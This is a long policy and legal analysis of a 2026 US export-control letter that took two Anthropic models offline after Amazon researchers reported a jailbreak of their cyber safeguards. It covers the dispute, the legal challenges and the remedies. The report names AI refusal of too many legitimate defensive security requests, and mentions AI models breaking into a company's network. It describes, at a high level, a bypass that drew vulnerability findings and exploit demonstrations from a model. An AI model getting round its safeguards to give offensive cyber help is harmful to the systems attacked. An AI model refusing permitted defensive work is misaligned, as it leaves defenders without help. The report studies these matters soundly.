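That afternoon the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. According to Herrera and Nolan, it came before the letter, as part of a demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Herrera and Nolan's account fits the other evidence better, because the order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it.

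The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, about four hours after Amodei's first call. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including release to foreigners inside the United States, such as the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. He told the company to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

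Lutnick relied on § 744.22(b), the military-intelligence paragraph, and on a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the ECRA provision before. Lawyers dispute whether either power covers remote access to a model.

Lutnick stated the risk that § 744.22 requires BIS to find, but he gave no facts to support it. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, while News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports seem to disagree, but both are right in a sense. Lutnick also gave no details of the jailbreak that Anthropic could act on, so the company had to infer the government's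 concern from the calls and from a report it believed to be the source.

By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Amodei realised what the order would mean in practice, he called Lutnick back, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

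Lutnick's order formally restricted foreigners and left Americans free to use both models. It led to a full shutdown only because Anthropic lacked an identity check. If the company had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 online for every American, including any criminal who knew the bypass. An export rule was therefore a poor way to address a faulty safeguard.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

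David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, gave the administration's side in a June 13 post, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he refused, and they "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks said Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate such a weapon was serious almost by definition. He denied that the controls were linked to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

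Anthropic replied in a June 12 statement that the bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that no developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

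Both sides agree that a bypass existed, that officials wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company kept it online until the letter came. Sacks's claim that Anthropic "refused" is about half right. Amodei clearly argued against withdrawal, but Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, so its real choice was whether to take the model down. It could hardly have fixed the flaw that afternoon, since the eventual repair took more than two weeks and officials rejected the first attempts.

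The best public evidence on the danger comes from tests that Anthropic reported on June 30, in which it gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, an attacker could have gotten the same help from a less capable model without using this bypass.

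Anthropic's results call for some caution because the company ran the tests itself and had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement. More importantly, the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, and a determined attacker might get more by the same route, which was what worried Sacks. But no official has published a test showing that the bypass led to abilities specific to Mythos, and until someone does, Anthropic has the stronger argument.

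Officials may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, citing one source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would fit the military-intelligence paragraph much better than a flaw in a consumer product does. If it was a motive, the company's arguments on Friday afternoon did not address it.

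Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. They wrote that other leading models had the same weakness. By June 16, nearly 150 people had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and feared a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

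This is fairly good support for Anthropic's claim that the findings were routine, since many of the signatories find flaws in code for a living. It is weaker evidence about the order as a whole, because the signatories could not see whatever the NSA had seen, and defenders who use such models have an interest in keeping them available.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of the people who had prepared those evaluations. They also asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether the company had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

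The members asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Rozenshtein had noted three days earlier that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. If the capability was common, officials needed some other reason for restricting only one company. The members also asked what criteria would lead the department to lift the requirement, since the letter did not give any.

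They requested a reply by June 26. On August 3, five senators were still asking the administration for its standards, its legal authority and the names of the responsible officials. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, they also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can repair, and a capability too dangerous to release.

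### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. Staff from the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices took part in the technical talks. Officials at first reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse.

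Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, two weeks after the order. In a second letter, he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

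Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days Mythos 5 was back in use while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was still offline. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the models. A vetted power company with Mythos 5 is probably a smaller risk than an anonymous member of the public with a jailbroken Fable 5. But the decision had little to do with nationality, since the exemption also covered the partners' foreign staff.

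On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Most foreign partners in Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out their access with the government.

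Anthropic's main technical change was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, had judged earlier versions of the fix inadequate, so the government did not rely only on the company's word.

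The remedy was still modest. The 99 percent figure applies to a single technique, and Anthropic continued to expect people to find others. The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding. As an example of how such caution can hurt defenders, the five senators cited a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into another company's network. The victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American ones refused too many of its requests.

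Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict is striking because CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the order, but Anthropic is the only public source for it. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for removing Fable 5 from the market looks weak. CAISI may have meant that they were strong in general but had one unacceptable gap.

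### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

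Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. Early access was voluntary under the executive order of June 2, but Anthropic now offered it when a new licence requirement was possible.

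The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

The draft scale helps explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score higher on the fourth, because asking a model to fix a codebase is an obvious request. An official who looks at how easy a bypass is will be alarmed by one that an engineer considers trivial because it adds little. If the two sides had agreed on a scale by June 12, they would have known what they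 were arguing about, though the scale would not have settled how much weight each criterion deserves.

By September 2 Lutnick was satisfied. "They've done what we asked," he said of Anthropic, in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### What customers lost

The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few companies could have built much around it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. But some customers were affected immediately. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, lost its main development tool and sued to have the order set aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 while they were using it to look for security flaws in their own systems, even though the order was meant to improve security.

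Customers also had no part in the process and got no notice from the government. Lifting the controls did not protect them from another shutdown. Spencer Fane pointed out that many service contracts have a gap for an 18-day shutdown, which is much longer than the brief outages for which a supplier gives credits but may be too short to justify ending the contract. The firm advised customers to write government shutdowns into their agreements and to have a substitute model ready.

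The five senators worried most about customers who would plan around the risk of another order. A foreign bank or ministry that has seen an American model disappear overnight may prefer a Chinese one whose weights it can download and keep. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after June 12. That is weak evidence, since Chinese AI shares can rise for many reasons, but foreign customers do have an incentive to switch. They cannot reduce the risk of being cut off by behaving well, because the order covered every foreign national regardless of country or conduct.

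### Who had assessed the risk?

Kessler, the head of BIS, had to explain the decision to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 15. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the decision. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global. He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

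He confirmed that the order had gone out without the interagency review that licence applications get, and said that none was required. Several agencies outside Commerce had still been involved. Bessent and Cairncross were on the calls, the NSA had seen Amazon's findings, and the President had approved the action, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. But the officials in those conversations were the ones already alarmed. In a formal review, the State Department might have asked what would happen to allied governments and companies that were relying on Mythos 5 for their defence. World leaders raised the subject at the G7 summit a few days later, when the models were already offline.

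Kessler's answer about CAISI is hard to check. Amazon reported the bypass on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, which left about a day to evaluate it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it finished them before the letter went out. CAISI could have relied on its earlier work with Anthropic's models, but the government had not objected to the release based on that work. Kessler could have cleared this up by giving the date of the evaluation and a short unclassified summary.

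Members also asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### How much was the speed worth?

The government removed both models worldwide little more than a day after hearing about the bypass. A published rule could have worked as quickly only if officials had foreseen the problem and written the rule beforehand. A developer that discovers a catastrophic flaw in its own model might welcome an authority that can act this fast, particularly against a rival that will not act.

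The argument that chip controls must come quickly to prevent stockpiling does not apply here, because nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on Anthropic's servers. Attackers can, however, keep the model's output, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software. A few days of access could therefore matter a great deal if the model was finding flaws that other models could not, and very little otherwise.

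Officials also had time to act before the launch. They knew the release date, had helped test the safeguards, and had been considering export controls for weeks. They could have asked for Fable 5 to be delayed before June 9 without taking away anything customers already had. Some of the haste on June 12 came from making a decision that the government could have made earlier.

One department imposed the order by letter within hours, but several agency heads had to approve Anthropic's changes before the order was lifted and both models returned 18 days later. It is impossible to tell how much of that time was spent on engineering and how much on repairing relations between the company and the administration.

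No one outside the government can say whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had not received any report of a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. If its comparison with other models holds in general, attackers could have switched to one of them that evening, and the order achieved almost nothing. If the NSA had evidence that the bypass unlocked more of Mythos's capabilities, the order may have closed a serious security gap. The comparative tests that the House members requested on June 18 would do much to settle this question.

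## Can the courts review such an order?

An American company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge then reads the evidence behind the decision, called the administrative record, and can set the decision aside if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that its own evidence contradicts. Companies can't challenge export controls this way, because section 4821 of title 50 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and its chapter on judicial review. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption and was then the only major export-control statute with one, according to the National Academies Press.

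Section 4821 has two exceptions, both for penalties. The Commerce Department must offer a hearing on the record before it can fine a company for breaking the export rules or the related rules on foreign boycotts. Anthropic could in theory have got such a hearing by ignoring the June letter and waiting for BIS to fine it, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution, and few companies would test an order that way.

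Despite the exemption, a company can still sue on two grounds: that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it (an *ultra vires* claim) or that it violated the Constitution.

### Going beyond the statute

The first kind is very hard to win, as a Chinese textile company found in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and ten other companies on the Entity List. It accused Changji of using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Changji denied this, sued, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the listing during the case.

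Changji had a respectable textual argument. ECRA tells the Secretary of Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten the United States under a policy set out in one paragraph. That paragraph mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights come up only in a later paragraph about foreign policy in general, so Changji concluded that the Secretary could not list a company for abusing them.

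The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to a catch-all clause in ECRA that lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Nothing in the statute prohibited listing human-rights abusers, so the Secretary could list them.

The strict standard of review largely decided the case. To win, a plaintiff must show that Congress barred review only by implication, that there is no other way to get review, and that the agency plainly broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. Katsas repeated an older description of such a claim as "a Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. Judges also defer further to the executive when the statute concerns national security or foreign policy. Changji asked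 for a less strict test because Congress had removed only one kind of review, but the court had rejected the same argument eleven days earlier in a case brought by the delivery company FedEx.

The court also doubted that an agency goes beyond its powers, in this sense, when it breaks its own regulations. BIS's rules require "specific and articulable facts" before it lists a company, and Changji complained that the department had given none. The judges declined to check the evidence, reasoning that doing so would recreate the kind of review that Congress had taken away.

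The court in *Changji Esquel* was deciding only on a preliminary injunction, and the company's due process claim was not part of the appeal. But the court's test binds every trial judge in Washington, where companies usually bring such cases.

### Notice and a chance to answer

The exemption is less likely to block constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit enforced this rule against a national security decision that Congress had shielded from review.

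In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell. Neither showed Ralls the evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's action, but when Ralls sued, the court held that the law did not clearly bar a complaint about procedure. Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government had to tell it about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

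Ralls won only a fairer procedure. The government could still withhold classified evidence, and the court never decided whether the wind farms were a threat. The company settled in 2015 and agreed to sell them.

The same court applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The government must notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and accept at least a written rebuttal, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Nine days later, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California summarised and relied on that ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a dispute about a different power.

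The June letter looks vulnerable under these cases. Officials called Anthropic before sending it, but the company had 90 minutes to act and no technical details to rebut. The government could argue that the matter was urgent because attackers might already have been using the bypass. Judges have accepted urgency where advance notice would let a suspected terrorist group move its money. The argument is plausible for June 12, because officials had heard of the bypass only the day before, but it does not explain why they sent no evidence afterwards.

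The government could also argue that Anthropic had no protected interest to lose. In an early twentieth-century case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. This argument is decent for customers in France or Japan, but weaker for engineers at the company's own offices in California. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers due process a negligible problem for a general scheme of approving AI models, but advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The June letter contained no such definition.

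If Anthropic had won on this ground, it would have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Officials could then have read the reply and kept the order in force.

### Unpublished rules and criminal trials

Secrecy raises a separate problem in criminal prosecutions. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a jury had convicted an Indonesian man of trying to send 100 riflescopes to his home country without a licence. The State Department's munitions list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and an official testified that this model was on the list. The department had never published or explained its decision to include the model, and prosecutors argued that no court could review that decision.

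The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, reversed the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that Pulungan knew he needed a licence, and they had too little evidence that he did. Judge Frank Easterbrook also compared a designation that officials keep in a drawer until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian governments, but the reversal did not rest on that comparison.

*Pulungan* therefore gives little help to a company that has received the letter. Anthropic knew which two models the order named. The case would be more useful to an employee or reseller who had never seen the letter, or in a dispute over an act the letter did not clearly cover. *Pulungan* also concerned the munitions list, which has its own statute and bar on review.

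### Is a model speech?

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, and two academics challenged the licensing rules under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told Junger he could export a printed book chapter containing the code, but not the code in electronic form.

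A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people ask permission before they speak. Courts allow such systems only with strict safeguards, but this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The next year, in Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that code also performs functions, and that the government has more room to regulate those functions than what the code expresses.

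Neither case produced a final ruling on export controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its Bernstein decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the trial court because of that change.

Both decisions also concerned human-readable code. A frontier model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it probably also protects the text that people produce with a model. They would class a restriction on remote access to models as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if the procedure is sound.

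That last condition is a problem for the June order, because the Bernstein panel objected to wide discretion without judicial review, which section 4821 preserves. The government's best reply, drawn from Junger's case, is that Lutnick was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of what its users wanted to express. This reply is strong when a user asks for exploit code but much weaker when a Canadian lawyer uses Fable 5 to draft a contract, and the order covered both uses.

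### Did Anthropic export anything?

Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, without ever receiving the models or their code.

BIS's past guidance favours the company. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied widely on these opinions, and Mayer Brown noted that all three were still on the bureau's website when the June letter went out. BIS added in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The closest the government had come to controlling AI models was a January 2025 rule that covered only weights, which the Trump administration dropped that May.

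The government might reply that heavy use of a model does reveal what is inside. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An engineer can do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS does not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, distillation should not count as a release either.

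A more promising theory treats the models' answers as the export, since users do receive them. Rozenshtein points out that "technology" under the EAR includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any class of answers, and it did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help to make. The theory would also cover only a small share of what people ask. To justify cutting off everyone, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

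The EAR also exempts software that its owner has published. If letting someone use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic could argue that it released Fable 5 to the world on June 9. The government would answer that software behind a login and terms of use is not published. That is probably right, but officials would then be arguing that customers had received the model under the rule on releases but not under the exemption for published software.

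The order has its clearest legal basis where it restricts Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and access to weights very likely is a release of technology. But this restriction was also the least useful one in June, since some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS lacked that power. Although the inference is natural, the D.C. Circuit would give it little weight. When Changji made the same argument from a pending bill on human-rights listings, the court answered that Congress may pass a law simply to settle a dispute, and that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

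The government would probably lose on this issue under ordinary review, because it had reversed seventeen years of guidance without explaining why. The outcome is much less certain under the test in *Changji Esquel*. ECRA defines an export by what it "includes" and does not exclude remote use, so a judge could find the government's reading strained and still let it stand.

### A worldwide order under a rule about listed countries

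Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and a few other countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign national's access to the models. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while they were evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown found a factual basis in the public record for some risk of military-intelligence use, given what the models could reportedly do, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

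The government's position is stronger than the mismatch suggests. The section covers the risk that an item will be diverted to a listed country, and diversion usually goes through a third country. A Chinese intelligence officer would open an account through a company in Singapore or with a stolen British identity, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. On that view, a narrower order would have been easy to evade.

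But under this argument, the list of countries would no longer limit anything, because any online product can be reached through a front. The section also refers to requiring a licence for *specific* exports, and all use by all foreigners does not seem specific. Lutnick's exemption of June 26, which readmitted the trusted partners' foreign staff, showed that he could narrow the restriction within two weeks.

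On the wording alone, this is probably the best argument against the letter, but a company might still lose on it. The list of countries is in a regulation, not in ECRA, and the D.C. Circuit doubts that breaking a regulation can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. The government could also say that ECRA itself authorises controls on any country and that Lutnick merely cited the wrong paragraph.

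### The process for emerging technologies

Lutnick's other legal basis is in the statute. Section 4817 of ECRA requires the President to run an interagency process to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, and that process must include a public notice and comment period. The Secretary then controls the identified technologies, using interim measures if necessary.

If its steps are read in order, section 4817 required the government to identify a technology, with other departments and the public involved, before restricting it. Nobody announced such a process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The general exemption in section 4821 does not remove this requirement, because it removes the Administrative Procedure Act's comment period but leaves ECRA's own comment period in place.

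The government's reply rests on the word "interim". One example of an interim control in Section 4817 is informing a person that it needs a licence, which is what Lutnick did. Requiring months of consultation first would make the power of little use in an emergency. The government could add that BIS asked for public comment in November 2018 on 14 broad fields of emerging technology, including AI.

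That last point is weak, because BIS used the 2018 notice to ask the public which technologies it should control, and the notice could not have identified a model that appeared more than seven years later. The argument about emergencies is better, but it depends on "interim" meaning "before identification", while the text provides for interim controls on technologies that the process has already identified. Of the three statutory and regulatory objections to the June letter, this one comes closest to the clear and mandatory command that *Changji Esquel* requires.

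Even so, a successful challenge to section 4817 would not have been enough, because Lutnick also cited section 744.22, where a company's best argument is about a regulation. Mark and Scher expect that a standing system for approving models would need a new act of Congress. A challenger could use their reasoning to argue that Congress should decide so large a matter openly, but judges who defer to the executive on national security might not be receptive.

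### The Legion lawsuit

No judge ruled on any of this. A customer, the software company Legion LegalTech, filed the only known suit over the letter on June 23, in the federal trial court in Washington. The order directly covered Legion's Canadian developers. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never recover the ground it was losing to competitors.

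Legion asked the court to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It claimed the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported Legion's further argument that no existing export classification covers cloud access to a model. The complaint also relied on a law that protects "informational materials" such as books and films from economic sanctions. That claim looks like a precaution, because the protection belongs to the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions, and Lutnick's letter did not rely on that statute.

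A customer will find it harder to challenge such an order than the company that receives the letter. Lutnick's order was directed at Anthropic, not Legion, and Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. Legion's complaint stressed that Anthropic had acted only under threat of penalties. Legion's Canadian staff would have lost access even if Anthropic had not cut off everyone.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Legion's lawyers were from Spencer Fane, which also published an analysis of the June 30 letter. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", and not only about Legion.

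### Why these orders seldom reach judgment

Such an order can end before a court rules on it. Changji waited two years after its listing for an appeal court's decision, which concerned only temporary relief. The June order lasted 18 days, less than the 60 days the federal government normally has to answer a complaint. Most of the chip letters also stopped applying within three months.

Once the government withdraws an order, a court will usually dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to suspend, but there are exceptions. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let an American continue his suit over the No Fly List, though the government had taken him off it years before, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the June controls, so Legion might well have persuaded a judge to let its case continue. But it would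 have been paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it, under a test that plaintiffs rarely pass.

Companies that receive a letter have even better reasons to negotiate. The officials who sent it can lift it in a day, and they also decide on the company's other licences. Nvidia and Enterprise Products both asked the government for permission to carry on. Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to a statement saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working towards a quick solution. The government also had a reason to settle. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American industry.

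Anthropic was hardly afraid of courts. It was already suing the same administration in two of them.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Those suits concerned a different power, but they show what judges can do when Congress lets them see the evidence. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, had used Anthropic's models since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under a 2010 law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

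Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days later. On August 27, after the government had produced its administrative record, she ruled for the company on nearly every claim, without a trial.

The record was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. It warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. The government's remaining claim was that officials could not trust a firm that had criticised them in the press. Lin also quoted an email that the memorandum's author sent to Anthropic's chief executive a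 day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and ignored the limits of the 2010 law. She also found the designation arbitrary. But she ruled for the government on the company's claim that the President's directive was *ultra vires*, the same kind of argument that *Changji Esquel* leaves open against an export letter.

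Anthropic would have found it harder to prove retaliation over Lutnick's June letter. Hegseth celebrated the export order in public, which a judge might count as evidence of motive. But the letter contained no insults about the company's politics, and Amazon's discovery gave officials a reason to act that had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions. The government would only have had to show that it would have sent the letter even without a retaliatory motive. An administrative record would have helped settle this by showing when CAISI evaluated the bypass and what it found.

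The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction, though both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold. In *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, a report carried by Michigan Public, NPR expected the government to fight the August ruling too.

Anthropic was less successful in its second suit. Hegseth had also excluded its products under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which gives a company 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. ECRA gives the recipient of a letter no such right. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion but agreed to expedite the case. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas, who wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion, worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.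 Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the two judges upheld the exclusion, over the dissent of Judge Karen Henderson. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Lin had treated the opacity of AI models as a reason to ask what made Anthropic's worse than anyone else's. The majority in Washington seems to have considered opacity and a lack of trust in the supplier enough to justify the exclusion. A right to full review therefore does not guarantee a sceptical judge, and a challenge to a future export letter would probably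 come before the same court.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

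## How does the 2026 pre-release review work, and is it voluntary?

Courts offer a developer little help once a letter has gone out, so much depends on what happens before release. The voluntary review comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The section is little more than a page long and leaves the details to a classified test and a framework that officials had yet to write.

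### What the order provides

Section 3 required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to produce two things within 60 days, by August 1.
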